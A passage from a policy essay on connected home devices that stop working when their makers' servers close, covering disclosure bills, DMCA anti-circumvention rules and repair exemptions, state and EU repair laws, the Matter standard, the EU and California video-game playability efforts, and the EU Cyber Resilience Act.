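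Supporters have the most trouble answering the objection about costs and benefits. The association says the bills would burden small and medium-sized makers "without clear evidence that these disclosures improve consumer outcomes". The FTC study and the survey show that buyers lack information, but not that they would use it. In a letter supporting SB 898, Consumer Reports (2026) predicted that makers would compete on how long their devices last, which is plausible but unproven. Amazon, Google and the maker of Philips Hue lights already publish how long they plan to provide security updates. This shows that large companies can do so, but it is little evidence that small ones can.

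Finally, the association says the bills duplicate the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary federal label with a code that buyers can scan for support details. Consumer Reports replies that a maker can stay out of the programme, or join and state that it does not plan to offer a support period. This seems a good answer, because the makers with the most to hide would be least likely to volunteer.

By June the association had added practical complaints about SB 898. It argued that makers may not know whom to notify, because owners resell and give away devices, and may not know six months ahead that support will end. The amended bill required emails only to owners whose addresses the maker already had. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) accepted the goal of transparency but objected to the bill's breadth. It won a narrower definition that covered only products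 that need the internet for their ordinary use as advertised. The narrower definition might have given makers a small reason to build devices that work offline, since some of these devices would have fallen outside the law.

### Comparing two locks

Suppose someone is choosing between two smart locks in March 2027. Lock A costs $180, with support guaranteed until the end of 2029. Lock B costs $240, with support guaranteed until the end of 2033. Lock A would come with 34 months of support, at about $64 a year, and Lock B with 82 months, at about $35 a year. Lock B looks like the better purchase, but today the buyer probably couldn't make even this comparison.

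A list of what each lock will lose when support ends would also help buyers compare them. A will lose remote unlocking and phone alerts, but its keypad and key will still open the door. B has no keypad or keyhole, and its app must log in through the maker's server, so it will stop working entirely. If both locks last twelve years mechanically, A costs $15 a year as a basic working lock, while B still costs about $35. A is the better choice for someone who cares mainly about getting through the door.

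Under the New York bill, buyers would see that list before the purchase. Under the California and Massachusetts bills, the maker could wait to disclose it until six months before support ended, so buyers would have only the dates, which favor B. If legislators choose disclosure over a design rule, the list is at least as important as the date.

Even with a complete label, the owner of B has a useless lock on January 1, 2034. The maker could have complied with any of the three disclosure bills by printing the correct date, keeping the server running until midnight and sending both notices, whether or not the lock still opened with a key.

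A support date also does not protect users from remote commands during the support period, such as the Colorado thermostat lock-out. It does not help a tenant, or someone who buys the house in 2033 and never sees the box or receives the emails.

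## The case for letting owners unlock and repair their devices

When a smart lock stops opening because its server has shut down, its motor, battery and radio usually still work. The owner lacks only software that accepts commands from someone other than the maker. Supporters of a right to unlock and repair want owners, or people they choose, to be free to supply that software. Under a modest version of this right, the law would stop prohibiting people from restoring local control themselves, and makers would not have to do anything. A stronger version would also require makers to provide what people need for the work, such as a description of how the device communicates or the digital key that unlocks its software.

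### Getting past the locks

A device's firmware is the built-in software that runs its hardware. Makers often use a secret key to sign it digitally, and the device rejects any firmware without a valid signature. The check usually starts in the bootloader, a small program that loads the firmware when the device powers up. If the maker has locked the bootloader, an owner can't avoid the check by replacing the firmware.

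Some devices need a key that is stored only on the maker's server. Riders needed such a key to unlock electric bicycles made by the Dutch company VanMoof. Shortly before VanMoof went bankrupt in 2023, a competitor released an app that helped riders retrieve their keys, according to *The Internet of Forgotten Things* (van ’t Schip, 2024). The app worked only because VanMoof's servers were still running.

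An owner who gets past these obstacles can replace the firmware completely, or keep most of it and connect the device to a different server. No Longer Evil's *Nest Thermostat Firmware Setup* shows owners how to change the server on the first two generations of Nest thermostat, which lost remote control when Google ended support in October 2025. The fix works roughly like this:

1. The owner connects the thermostat to a computer and installs an altered copy of its firmware. This is possible because the protection on these early models is weak.
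2. The thermostat looks for the Nest server by name, much as a browser looks for a website. The altered firmware contains an entry that sends it to another address.
3. The thermostat asks the server to prove its identity with a digital certificate. The altered firmware trusts a new issuer of certificates, so the substitute server passes.
4. The substitute server sends messages in the format the thermostat expects, and the owner can again change the temperature remotely.

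This does not make the remote features work offline. No Longer Evil recommends that owners use the server it hosts, so most of them depend on a small project instead of Google. Owners can run the server themselves and control the device over their home network, but the project reserves that option for advanced users. It also mentions a replacement circuit board that fits inside the Nest. This may be the safest legal choice, since an owner who removes Google's board doesn't need to break the lock on its software.

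### The American ban on breaking digital locks

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 to encourage copyright owners, who were worried about copying, to release their work in digital form. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which the DMCA added, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so an owner who bypasses a thermostat's signature check can break the law without making a pirated copy.

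A wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain is a crime. The maximum penalty for a first offence is a $500,000 fine, five years in prison, or both, according to Counsel Stack's *Criminal offenses and penalties*. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue someone who fixes a thermostat at home, but someone who unlocks one for a cash prize would have more reason to worry.

Court decisions on section 1201 are rare. Asay (2024) found just over 200 opinions in nearly 25 years, about nine a year. This could mean that the ban matters little in practice, or that it deters people so well that companies seldom need to sue. It probably discourages businesses more than hobbyists, because a company that wanted to sell unlocking kits would need investors, insurers and shops to accept the legal risk.

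Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Project DISCO, a technology-policy blog, describes how the 2018 round created an exemption for repairing home equipment such as thermostats and refrigerators. The Federal Register (2024) contains the current exemptions, and they treat similar products quite differently:

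| Product | What the owner may break the lock to do |
|---|---|
| Consumer devices in general, including thermostats and smart locks | Diagnose, maintain or repair the device |
| Voice assistants | Run other lawfully obtained software, or remove software |
| Routers and network hubs | Run other lawfully obtained software |
| Cars, boats and farm vehicles | Diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a function |
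| Video games whose authentication server has closed | Restore access for local play |

The general exemption defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, with any changes the maker has authorised. If a thermostat came with phone control, a substitute server arguably restores it. Adding home-network control that the thermostat never had looks more like modification, which the exemption allows for a car but not for a thermostat. The games exemption explicitly covers closed servers. It applies once the copyright owner has announced the end of server support and withdrawn it, or after six months without service. The consumer-device exemption has no such clause, so the owner of a lock that stopped working when its server closed would have to argue that replacing the server counts as repair.

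The exemptions also expire. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of them from October 2027 to October 2030. Supporters of new or broader exemptions must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents by February 22, 2027, and anyone replying in support by March 22. In *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, Gayed (2026) counts 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions. One proposed class would let owners remove smart TV software that identifies what they watch, and another concerns repair more broadly.

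Medical device repair is the exception, and it shows how insecure an exemption can be. On September 1, 2026, a federal appeals court rejected the device industry's challenge to the exemption for these repairs. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that the court considered using the software for repairs to be fair use, which doesn't infringe copyright. Eight weeks later, the Copyright Office removed the exemption from its quick renewal process because Philips and others had opposed it and one trade group had supplied new evidence. Supporters now have to make their full case again.

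In March 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division supported renewing and expanding the repair exemptions, as Lathrop GPM's *FTC and DOJ Recommend Renewing and Expanding Right to Repair Exemptions* describes. But someone still has to apply for them every three years. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which promotes free software, announced in August 2026 that it had applied again for all the exemptions it helped to win, including those for TVs and routers (*Freedom for Hacking!!1*). In the April 2026 report *Unbalanced Interests*, Weinberg estimates that one recent round took thousands of unpaid hours across dozens of organisations. Weinberg, who has taken part since the 2010 round, thinks the process produces very little benefit for anyone. That seems too harsh for a thermostat owner who relies on the repair exemption, but it is a fair criticism of a system that makes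 the same people prove the same need each time.

### Why nobody can hand over the tool

Section 1201 (reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*) separately bans making, importing, offering or providing a product or service for breaking access locks. The ban applies if the product or service's main purpose is to break such locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that purpose. The exemptions granted every three years don't affect this ban. Only Congress can add exemptions to it, according to the Copyright Office's public guide, *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026).

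Suppose an engineer and her neighbour own the same thermostat, and its maker has closed the server. If restoring phone control counts as repair, the engineer may break the lock on her own thermostat. But if she emails her unlocking program to the neighbour, she has provided a tool, which the repair exemption does not cover. The neighbour may also unlock his thermostat, but nobody may give him a tool to do it. Even writing his own program carries some risk, because the statute's list of banned acts includes "manufacture", although the words "or otherwise traffic in" suggest that Congress was thinking of distribution.

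According to Project DISCO, the 2018 exemption allowed independent repair services to break the lock on an owner's behalf, so the neighbour could ask one to do it. However, the tool ban also covers services, so a shop that advertised "we unlock dead thermostats" would take a bigger risk than one that unlocked a thermostat during an ordinary repair.

One permanent exception may help, because it lets people break a lock to learn how to make an independently written program work with an existing one, and share the necessary tools only for that purpose. A programmer who studied a thermostat's messages and wrote a new server from scratch could reasonably claim this exception. Someone who distributed an altered copy of the maker's firmware would have a weaker claim, since that program isn't independently written and copying it may infringe copyright anyway.

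Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rejects DMCA Constitutional Challenge* (2024) criticises a ruling that section 1201 does not violate the right to free expression. With that challenge rejected, reform is left to Congress. The Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* lists four possible reforms: repeal the ban on breaking access locks, apply it only when someone also infringes copyright, simplify the exemption process, or pay for people to take part in it. None of these would be enough for the neighbour, because the engineer still couldn't send him her program unless Congress also changed the tool ban.

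### State repair laws

State repair laws require makers to share parts, tools and instructions. New York, Minnesota, California, Oregon, Colorado and Washington passed laws on consumer electronics between 2022 and 2025. California's law also covers household appliances, but New York's excludes them. Oregon, Colorado and Washington restrict parts pairing, in which software makes a device reject a replacement part that the maker hasn't approved. Those restrictions come closest to addressing software locks, but they are meant for someone replacing a screen or a battery and don't require a maker to unlock firmware so that the owner can connect the device to a different server.

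Three more states have followed. Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026) explains their laws to repair shops. Connecticut's took effect on July 1, 2026, and Texas's on September 1. Kansas's will apply only to equipment made for sale there from July 1, 2027. The Texas law gives makers up to a year after a device's first sale in the state to supply parts, tools and documents. It also lets them require remote authorisation or an internet connection before a part or tool will work. If a maker shuts down its authorisation server, a shop with the right part and manual could still be unable to complete the repair.

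Only the state attorney general can enforce the repair laws in Texas, Connecticut and Kansas, so an owner whose thermostat maker refuses to supply a tool can complain but can't sue under them. Fight to Repair reported uneven compliance with California's law a year after it took effect. Some companies provided little documentation, delayed access to it or charged prohibitive prices, though compliance had improved. Regulators were planning audits and possible penalties. None of this is much evidence about software locks, because the complaints were about manuals, tools and cost.

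### The European repair directive

The European Union adopted Directive 2024/1799 in June 2024 and gave member states until July 31, 2026 to apply its repair rules. Makers of listed products must repair a faulty item at the customer's request, free or for a reasonable price, even when the seller is no longer liable for the fault. The original list includes washing machines, dishwashers, refrigerators, tumble dryers, vacuum cleaners, televisions, phones and tablets. Thermostats, smart locks, cameras and speakers are not on it.

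The directive also forbids makers of the listed products from using contract terms, hardware or software that impede repair. This ban is broader than the American rules on parts pairing, but it allows obstacles justified by "legitimate and objective factors", including the protection of intellectual property. A maker could argue that signed firmware is justified because it keeps attackers out. The directive also requires makers to charge reasonable prices for the parts and tools they supply. In a consumer survey cited by Right to Repair Europe, 68% named the cost of parts as an obstacle to repair.

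None of these American or European repair laws requires a maker to leave a device working without its server. A refrigerator owner in the EU can demand a repair if the compressor fails. If the app that sets the temperature loses its server, the owner would have to argue that this is a defect the maker must repair, and the maker would have to still exist. Van ’t Schip finds a similar gap in EU rules on updates, which mostly assume that the manufacturer will survive. The paper proposes that makers prepare for their own failure so that a device's users can maintain it together without them, which is a stronger form of the right to unlock because it requires the maker to act.

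### Bose opened its interface, and Google did not

Bose launched its SoundTouch speakers in 2013 at $399 to $1,500. In October 2025, it announced that cloud support would end in February 2026. Owners would have lost the app and most wireless features under the original plan, according to It's FOSS's *Bose SoundTouch End of Life Gets Less Painful With Public API Release*. After customers objected, Bose postponed the cutoff to May 6, 2026, wrote an update that lets the app control speakers over the home network, and published documentation for the API, the set of commands that other software can send to the speakers.

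The Bose app can still set up a speaker, change the volume, pause music and group speakers, according to Bose (2026). Owners can also play music through Bluetooth, a cable, AirPlay or Spotify Connect. They can no longer browse music services in the app, use Alexa or pair two of the smallest speakers for stereo. Bose also withdrew support for presets, the buttons that start a favourite station, though it says some existing ones may still work.

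Bose did well at preserving the speakers' basic function. They play music, and owners can control them by hand or over the home network. However, Bose published instructions for communicating with its firmware but not the means to replace it, so outside programmers have no official way to fix a serious flaw. Bose itself has stopped security updates and advises owners to keep the speakers on a secure private network. The app is available only "until further notice", although the published commands would let someone write another.

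Owners of the early Nests had to rely on outsiders. Fight to Repair explains that Google's software locks stopped them from installing their own software or connecting the thermostat to independent smart-home systems. The FULU Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for device owners' rights, offered a reward to anyone who could get past the locks, and No Longer Evil won it. FULU pays at least $10,000 for a working fix and matches up to $10,000 in donations, according to TechSpot. Its other targets include GE refrigerators that reject unapproved water filters and Molekule air purifiers that do the same with air filters. A bounty for the Xbox Series X has passed $30,000.

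FULU has also paid for work on products that lost functions while their makers were still operating. In FULU's newsletter, *Clippy Army*, O'Reilly (2025) announced winners for work on Echelon exercise machines and Futurehome hubs. In the same issue, FULU asked readers to press Congress to reform section 1201. FULU warns participants that their work may conflict with the law, and a commenter on the Software Freedom Conservancy's social media page complained that FULU was encouraging people to take that risk without legal protection.

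The Conservancy thinks Nest owners already had rights that the company ignored. Nest built its thermostats on Linux, a free operating system whose licence requires companies that distribute it to make the source code available. The Conservancy accuses Nest of locking the devices and failing to provide the complete code. If that is right, some owners may need the existing licence enforced more than they need a new law. But the licence covers only the Linux part of the software, and enforcing it wouldn't replace the Nest servers.

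Bose's solution was much easier for everyone except Bose. Its engineers knew how the speakers worked and could send the new app to every owner. An outsider had to rediscover how the Nest worked, and each owner then had to find the fix and install it. But Bose acted voluntarily, after public complaints about an expensive product from a well-known brand. A maker of cheap cameras with no reputation to protect would have less reason to do the same, and a bankrupt one might have no engineers left. Volunteers have sometimes done the work instead. Tsai, in *Bose Opens SoundTouch API*, recalls that owners of Pebble smartwatches built a replacement for the company's services after it closed in 2016.

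### Would unlocking make homes less safe?

A signature check that stops an owner from changing the firmware also stops an intruder. If a maker removed the check from every thermostat it had sold, someone who broke in over the internet could install malicious firmware that survived a restart. Faulty firmware could also leave the heating stuck on or off.

A maker can reduce the first risk by requiring a physical act to unlock the device, such as holding down a button while connecting a cable, which a remote intruder can't do. The maker could also have the device erase stored passwords when it is unlocked, and put the button on the indoor side of a smart lock. The second risk is harder to remove, but a law could exempt separate safety parts, such as the cut-out that stops a boiler from overheating. An owner doesn't need to change those parts to restore phone control.

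The Nest fix has a different weakness. Whoever runs the substitute server can learn about the household's heating and send commands to the thermostat, so the owner has to trust the new operator as much as the old one. The fix also keeps much of Google's old firmware, so it may leave old security holes open. But Google had already stopped updating the thermostat, so the fix should be compared with an unsupported Nest. An owner can make an unsupported Nest fairly safe by disconnecting it, but then loses remote control.

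Better security also makes permission to unlock less useful. Outsiders could alter the early Nests because their locks were weak. If a newer device has its trusted key built into the hardware, its owner might be legally allowed to change the firmware but have no practical way to do it. Only the stronger form of the right would help with such devices, because it would require the maker to provide an unlocking method or at least publish a local interface, as Bose did. Louis Rossmann, a repair campaigner who pledged $5,000 for a Futurehome fix, argues for the local interface and thinks people don't really own a device without one.

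### Few owners can do this themselves

Supporters argue that the right to alter firmware helps even the majority who will never do it themselves, just as people who can't repair a boiler benefit from the right to hire someone who can. With software, one person's work can also serve everyone who owns the same model. No Longer Evil already offers an installer with a graphical interface, so owners don't have to type commands. The tool ban limits this benefit because it discourages the few people with the skill from helping everyone else.

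Finding a fix also looks cheap compared with replacing devices. At FULU's base rate, bounties for all 184 products in the FTC's study would cost $1.84 million. This is a rough lower bound, since some locks would take far more work to break and others might prove unbreakable. It also leaves out the yearly cost of running substitute servers.

Even without the tool ban, help would go first to popular products with devoted owners. A $20 smart plug from a forgotten brand might never attract a volunteer, and a tenant may not be allowed to alter the landlord's lock. Some owners will throw a device away before they learn that a fix exists. The right to unlock is most useful for expensive, long-lived products that many people own, and it helps least when someone needs the device to work on the day the server closes.

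## The case against a new legal duty

Opponents can object to a new duty without defending makers that disable working products. They can argue that the duty would make every buyer pay for a fallback that few will ever need, and that makers are already adding local control for commercial reasons. The closest legislative test concerns video games. In June 2026, the European Commission declined to propose a duty to keep games playable after their servers close, and a California bill with a similar aim failed in committee.

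### What a fallback would cost

Some connected products are services with hardware attached. People pay for a monitored burglar alarm because someone in a control room responds when it goes off, and without that response, a siren is a different product. A law could exempt such products, but makers of ordinary products might then relabel theirs as services. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Sending Games to a Farm Upstate*, a law firm's critique of the California bill, predicts that exempting subscription games would push developers toward subscriptions.

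The objection for ordinary hardware is cost. A lock that opens only by app needs a motor, a radio and a battery. To work offline for a visitor without a phone, it also needs a keypad or a keyhole. The maker has to secure two interfaces and test the lock with the server, without it, and on an intermittent connection, and again after each update. If every command passes through the server, the maker can fix some flaws there for all its customers at once, but to fix a flaw in the local interface, it has to update every lock.

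Much of this is engineering work that costs about the same for 5,000 locks as for a million, which is why opponents worry about small companies. If it cost $200,000, for example, a maker selling a million locks would spend 20 cents on each, and one selling 5,000 would spend $40. Pierre-Louis (2026), who heads the Entertainment Software Association (ESA), the video game industry's trade group, says in *Misguided California bill would harm video game makers, players* that nearly two-thirds of American game software companies have fewer than ten employees.

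But servers cost money too, and a maker that sells a plug once for $15 may have to run a server to support it for ten years. Stacey on IoT, a site about connected devices, noted these continuing costs after Samsung closed a cloud service and device makers had to move to alternatives such as AWS. A small company might save money by designing for local control from the start. The duty would be most expensive for a company that has already built its product around a server.

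### How far Matter gets without a law

The Matter standard is the opponents' best evidence that makers will provide local control without a mandate. *Benefits of Matter 1 Local Connection* explains that apps and hubs control Matter devices over the home network and that the maker's cloud is optional. For example, when someone uses an iPhone app built on Google's smart-home software to turn off a group of four Matter lamps, the software splits the request into separate commands and sends them locally if the lamps and a home hub are on the same network, according to Google's *Connectivity on iOS*. The lamps would still respond during an internet outage, unlike a lamp that works only through its maker's cloud.

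Matter devices can still depend on the cloud for some things. A phone away from home generally needs a server to reach the house, and makers can keep extra features in their own apps. Silicon Labs' *When Your Matter Smart Home Device Might Need An App* describes the standard as a baseline and acknowledges that owners may not be able to delete all their other smart-home apps. Some makers require an account before they enable Matter on a product, according to Home Assistant. If such a maker closed its servers, someone who bought the product second-hand might never be able to turn on local control.

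Adoption of Matter has grown quickly. The vendor Snowball Tech, citing the 2026 Matter Open Day, reports more than 7,100 certified products in over 21 categories. Early products were mostly lights, plugs and sensors, but the standard has included cameras since version 1.5, released in November 2025. The Connectivity Standards Alliance (2026), which runs Matter, launched version 1.6 in June along with an update to its product security standard. *The Matter Standard in 2026* reports that IKEA sells certified products for well under ten dollars. A company of IKEA's size can therefore provide home-network control cheaply, though its prices are weak evidence of what a small maker would pay.

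The 7,100 figure counts certified products, not sales, so it doesn't show what share of new devices have local control. The big platforms have also been slow in some respects. ABI Research's *A Big Boost for Matter* welcomes IKEA's plan for more than 20 new Matter products but says that large ecosystem companies are holding back the standard's growth. Google added local Matter control to its Android home app only in November 2025, three years after the standard's first release, according to *Matter News from the Web*. Before then, the app didn't send local Matter commands even if the owner's lamp accepted them.

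Matter lets owners control devices over their home network and makes it easier to disconnect them from the internet. But it is a communication standard, so it doesn't require locks to have keypads or heaters to have off switches. A Matter thermostat can also stay connected to its maker's cloud, through which a utility could still lock the temperature at 79°F. The case for relying on Matter is therefore good for lights and plugs, which most people can already turn on by hand, but much weaker for locks and heating.

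### The European initiative on video games

In 2024, the publisher Ubisoft shut down the servers for The Crew, a racing game that people mainly played alone but that needed a constant internet connection, so buyers could no longer play it. Ubisoft offered refunds to "recent" buyers without giving precise criteria, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Server-connected games* (2026). The shutdown led to the Stop Killing Games campaign, which included a European citizens' initiative, "Stop Destroying Videogames", asking the European Commission to propose a law. The Commission has to reply to such an initiative but can refuse the request. This one collected 1,294,188 verified signatures, according to TechSpot's *Stop Killing Games lost its biggest battle despite 1.3 million signatures*.

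The organisers wanted publishers that sell or license games in the EU to leave them playable. Under their proposal, a publisher could not disable a game remotely until it had given players a reasonable way to continue without the publisher's help. The organisers didn't ask for ownership of the games or expect publishers to spend money on them after support ended. They also told EU officials that the rule should apply only to games not yet developed, so that studios could plan for it.

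On June 16, 2026, the Commission refused. The European Commission's *On the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026) concludes that a legal duty "would not be proportionate", for several reasons:

- **Intellectual property.** Copyright owners can decide how long a licence lasts. Games may also contain music, brands or likenesses that the publisher has licensed for a limited time, and releasing server software could expose trade secrets.
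- **Cost.** Publishers would have to pay for engineering, testing and licence renewals. The Commission cited a survey finding that 26% of European game developers had been laid off within 12 months in 2024–2025.
- **Freedom to end a service.** Publishers, like other traders, can in principle stop providing a service.
- **Safety.** Games could become less secure without support, and private servers might have poor moderation.
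- **Existing law.** Sellers must tell buyers how long a contract lasts and how it can end. Buyers may get a partial refund if a game closes too soon. Someone who paid in advance for five years and got four could recover the price of the fifth.

The refund is harder to calculate when the contract has no fixed length, because it depends on how long the buyer could reasonably have expected the game to last. The EU's highest court had not yet ruled on the relevant directive, which has applied since January 2022.

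The cost argument is weaker because the European Commission didn't estimate the cost. The Commission also rejected the duty for all games, although some need a server only to check that the player has a valid copy. The European Consumer Organisation had argued that publishers could easily keep those games working. The Commission may be right about large multiplayer games, but it doesn't explain in its reply why a narrower duty for single-player games would be disproportionate.

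The Commission promised to begin talks with the industry and consumer groups by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code for closing games, instead of proposing a law. The talks do not seem to have produced a code by early December. Any code may become a benchmark in practice, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission stops short of imposing mandatory requirements* (2026). William Fry's *EU declines video game playability mandate* reports that campaigners now want the European Parliament to put their demands into the planned Digital Fairness Act.

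### California's choice of offline version, patch or refund

California's AB 1921, by Assemblymember Chris Ward, gave publishers more ways to comply. They would have to warn players 60 days before ending a service that a game needed for "ordinary use". Once the service ended, they would have to stop selling copies that depended on it and provide a version that worked independently, a patch with the same effect, or a refund. The bill exempted free games, subscriptions, and games that buyers could permanently download at purchase for offline use.

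GovBuddy's *AB 1921* (2026) defines ordinary use as using a game's core features as a buyer would reasonably expect from its advertising. This resembles the idea of a basic function, and it would stop a publisher from choosing a narrow definition after the sale. But it could also cover features that can't work without a server. In a game sold for its online battles, playing against other people is the ordinary use. A lock advertised as one you can "open from anywhere" would raise the same problem, so a home-device law would need to distinguish between opening the door and opening it remotely.

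Industry estimates of the burden were broad. The ESA told legislators that the bill could affect hundreds of thousands of games, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1921 (Ward)* (2026). The same analysis estimated that enforcement would cost the state at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if the Department of Justice hired staff for the work. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thought that rebuilding an online game to run offline or on private servers could cost at least as much as adapting it for another console or computer, but gave no dollar figure.

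Pierre-Louis also warned that every game could become "a permanent obligation". That overstates the bill, which would have let a publisher close its servers and stop work on a game once it had provided one of the options. Some publishers have already provided such an option voluntarily. Ubisoft added an offline mode to The Crew 2, according to PC Gamer's *Game industry lobby group that argued against preservation efforts from libraries*. Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* reports that an update let MultiVersus players continue offline after the game's 2025 shutdown if they had logged in during the months before it. These examples show that some online games can be made to work offline, but not how much it costs to do so.

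The Assembly passed AB 1921 by 43 votes to 16 on May 27. LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) records four votes in favour, three against and four abstentions in the Senate's business committee on June 29, which was too little support for the bill to advance. The committee unanimously agreed to allow reconsideration, but a campaign volunteer said the bill was finished for the session and that supporters would try again in California and other states.

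The vote is weak evidence against a simpler duty, because the hearing suggests that some senators objected to the bill's details more than to its aim. Another committee had asked Ward for more options, so he had added two involving private servers run by players. The ESA's witness called such servers illegal and said the industry considered them piracy. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development* (2026), Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas agrees with refunds but finds the other options confusing. Senator Caroline Menjivar asks whether artists would still be paid for licensed songs, and whether buyers should have permanent access at all. The refund was also unfinished, since Ward wanted the amount to shrink with time, but the amended bill based it on the game's highest price in its last 12 months, however long someone had played.

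### Which objections apply to a heater or a lock

The copyright objection mostly doesn't apply to a heater. Its firmware is copyrighted, but the owner already has a copy inside the device, and producing heat doesn't require licensed music or likenesses. A maker can fit a dial without publishing its server software. Copyright matters more if the law requires makers to release code for others to modify, which is a different duty.

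A connected lock, unlike a multiplayer game, doesn't need other users online to work, so multiplayer design isn't an obstacle to requiring offline use. Some home products do depend on people or information elsewhere, such as a monitored alarm or a speaker that reads the news, but part of each can usually work offline.

The security objection applies only partly to home devices. Unlike an unsupported online game, an old heater with its own controls can still heat without a network connection.

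The argument about existing law is weaker for a lock than for a game. A player who receives a fair refund has lost some entertainment, but a partial refund weeks later doesn't help someone locked out at midnight. A refund may be enough for a decorative lamp.

The concern about proportionality still applies in full, because every buyer would pay for the fallback while only some would lose the server. Suppose a keypad and its testing add $8 to the price of a $200 lock, and one lock in twenty loses its server during its working life. Buyers would then pay $160 in total for each lock the keypad saves, which seems reasonable, since the alternative is a new lock and perhaps a locksmith. If only one lock in a hundred loses its server, the total rises to $800, and the duty is much harder to justify on these grounds alone. Adding just $1 to the price of a $10 bulb would mean spending $20 for each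 bulb saved, even if one in twenty lost its server.

These figures are invented, and the two sides would have to measure the real extra cost per device and how often devices lose their servers. The calculation leaves out ordinary outages, when a keypad helps people even if their lock's maker is still in business, and the greater harm from losing heat or access to a home. Counting both would strengthen the case for a duty covering locks and heaters. The bulb may already work from a wall switch, so its owner has less to gain.

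The cost to small device makers deserves some weight, though the evidence from video games is mixed. The European Commission, using a list compiled by campaigners, found that games from smaller studios tend to stay playable, while shutdowns more often affect mobile games and games with continual online updates. This may be because small studios make simpler games. If small device makers also build simpler products, a duty to keep only the basic function working may cost them less than opponents fear.

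### When the maker is bankrupt

AB 1921 would have required a publisher to act on the day it closed a service. A solvent company could write a patch or pay refunds, but a bankrupt one might not have the engineers or money to do either. It might also be unable to give 60 days' notice, because its hosting company could cut off the servers over an unpaid bill. Only the state's attorney general or a district attorney could sue under the bill, and a court order would do little if the company had no money or staff left.

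Suppose a lock maker fails after selling 50,000 locks at $200 each, and the law requires full refunds. The company owes its customers $10 million and its suppliers and others another $10 million. After lenders with a claim on specific assets have taken their share, $1 million remains. If customers rank equally with the other creditors, each receives five cents on the dollar, or $10 for a lock that no longer opens. Countries rank creditors differently, but even a higher rank doesn't help customers if no money remains.

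A duty of design avoids most of this because the maker has to comply before the sale, while it still has staff and income. The maker pays for a lock's keypad when it builds the lock and recovers the cost in the price. If the company later collapses, nobody has to write a patch, run a server or find the owner, because the keypad is already on the door. AB 1921 included a similar solution. It would have exempted publishers that offered a permanent offline download at the time of purchase from any further duty when they closed their servers.

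A regulator can also check a design before anyone buys it, but can't test a promise about shutdown until the maker is closing the service. Lawmakers could back the promise by requiring companies to buy insurance or set money aside. That would help with refunds, but someone would still have to write the patch, and premiums would probably be highest for new companies with no record.

A later update could remove the offline function that the design duty requires. Whoever buys a bankrupt maker's servers may also gain the power to send updates, as Futurehome's customers discovered when the new owners began charging for functions that had been free. A rule against such updates would have to bind the new owner as well as the original maker. An update can't remove a mechanical keyhole, so a keyhole is safer than a keypad in this respect.

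## What European cybersecurity law requires

European cybersecurity law may already require some home devices to work offline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, requires makers to protect the availability of a connected product's "essential and basic functions". The wording leaves open whether a smart lock must open when its server is down or whether the maker must only run a dependable server. The second reading fits the rest of the act better, so most home devices probably don't have to work offline, though this is less certain for locks and heating.

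### How the Cyber Resilience Act works

The act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software together with the remote processing it needs. Part I of its essential requirements lists security properties that a product must have, such as protection against unauthorised access. Part II covers how the maker finds and fixes flaws after the sale.

A company that wants to sell a thermostat in the EU will have to:

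1. Assess the cybersecurity risks, taking into account how people will use the thermostat and for how long.
2. Decide which of thirteen listed security properties apply to it, and justify in its technical file any that it leaves out.
3. Build the thermostat accordingly and set a support period.
4. Check that the product conforms, which a thermostat maker can do itself.
5. Sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking, the maker's statement that the product meets EU rules.

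A harmonised standard turns these general requirements into specific ones for a type of product. Once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the requirements it covers. Makers can use another method, but then they have to show that their product meets the requirements. The act lists smart locks, security cameras, baby monitors, alarm systems and voice assistants as "important" products. Their makers need an outside assessor unless they fully apply a harmonised standard or an equivalent scheme, so standards matter more for these products than for thermostats.

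During the support period, the maker must fix vulnerabilities and provide free security updates. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless they will probably use it for less. A lock that lasts twelve years should therefore get more than five years of support, although the maker may also consider what its competitors offer. None of the American state bills ended up with a fixed minimum. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. But the act defines support as handling vulnerabilities, which doesn't clearly include keeping a server running. Consumer Reports' first model law had the same gap.

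Most of the act applies from December 11, 2027. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 11, 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The guidance on the act that the Commission published in July 2026 didn't change any dates, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Apart from the reporting duty, the act doesn't cover products on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, so the availability rule won't cover an unmodified lock bought in 2026.

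### Local operation or a reliable server?

The availability rule is point 2(h) of Annex I, Part I. Where it applies, a product must "protect the availability of essential and basic functions, also after an incident", including through defences against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. The act doesn't define essential or basic functions, but a lock's surely include opening the door, and a thermostat's surely include controlling the heating.

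The argument for local operation rests on the words "also after an incident". The act takes its definition of an incident from NIS 2, an EU cybersecurity directive, which defines it as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that network and information systems provide. An attack that takes a lock maker's servers offline for three days is an incident, and an app-only lock can keep its basic function only if it can open without those servers. A second data centre doesn't help if the attack reaches both. The act also requires makers to minimise the impact of incidents, including on users' health and safety, which would be hard to reconcile with a lock that keeps a family out of their home for three days.

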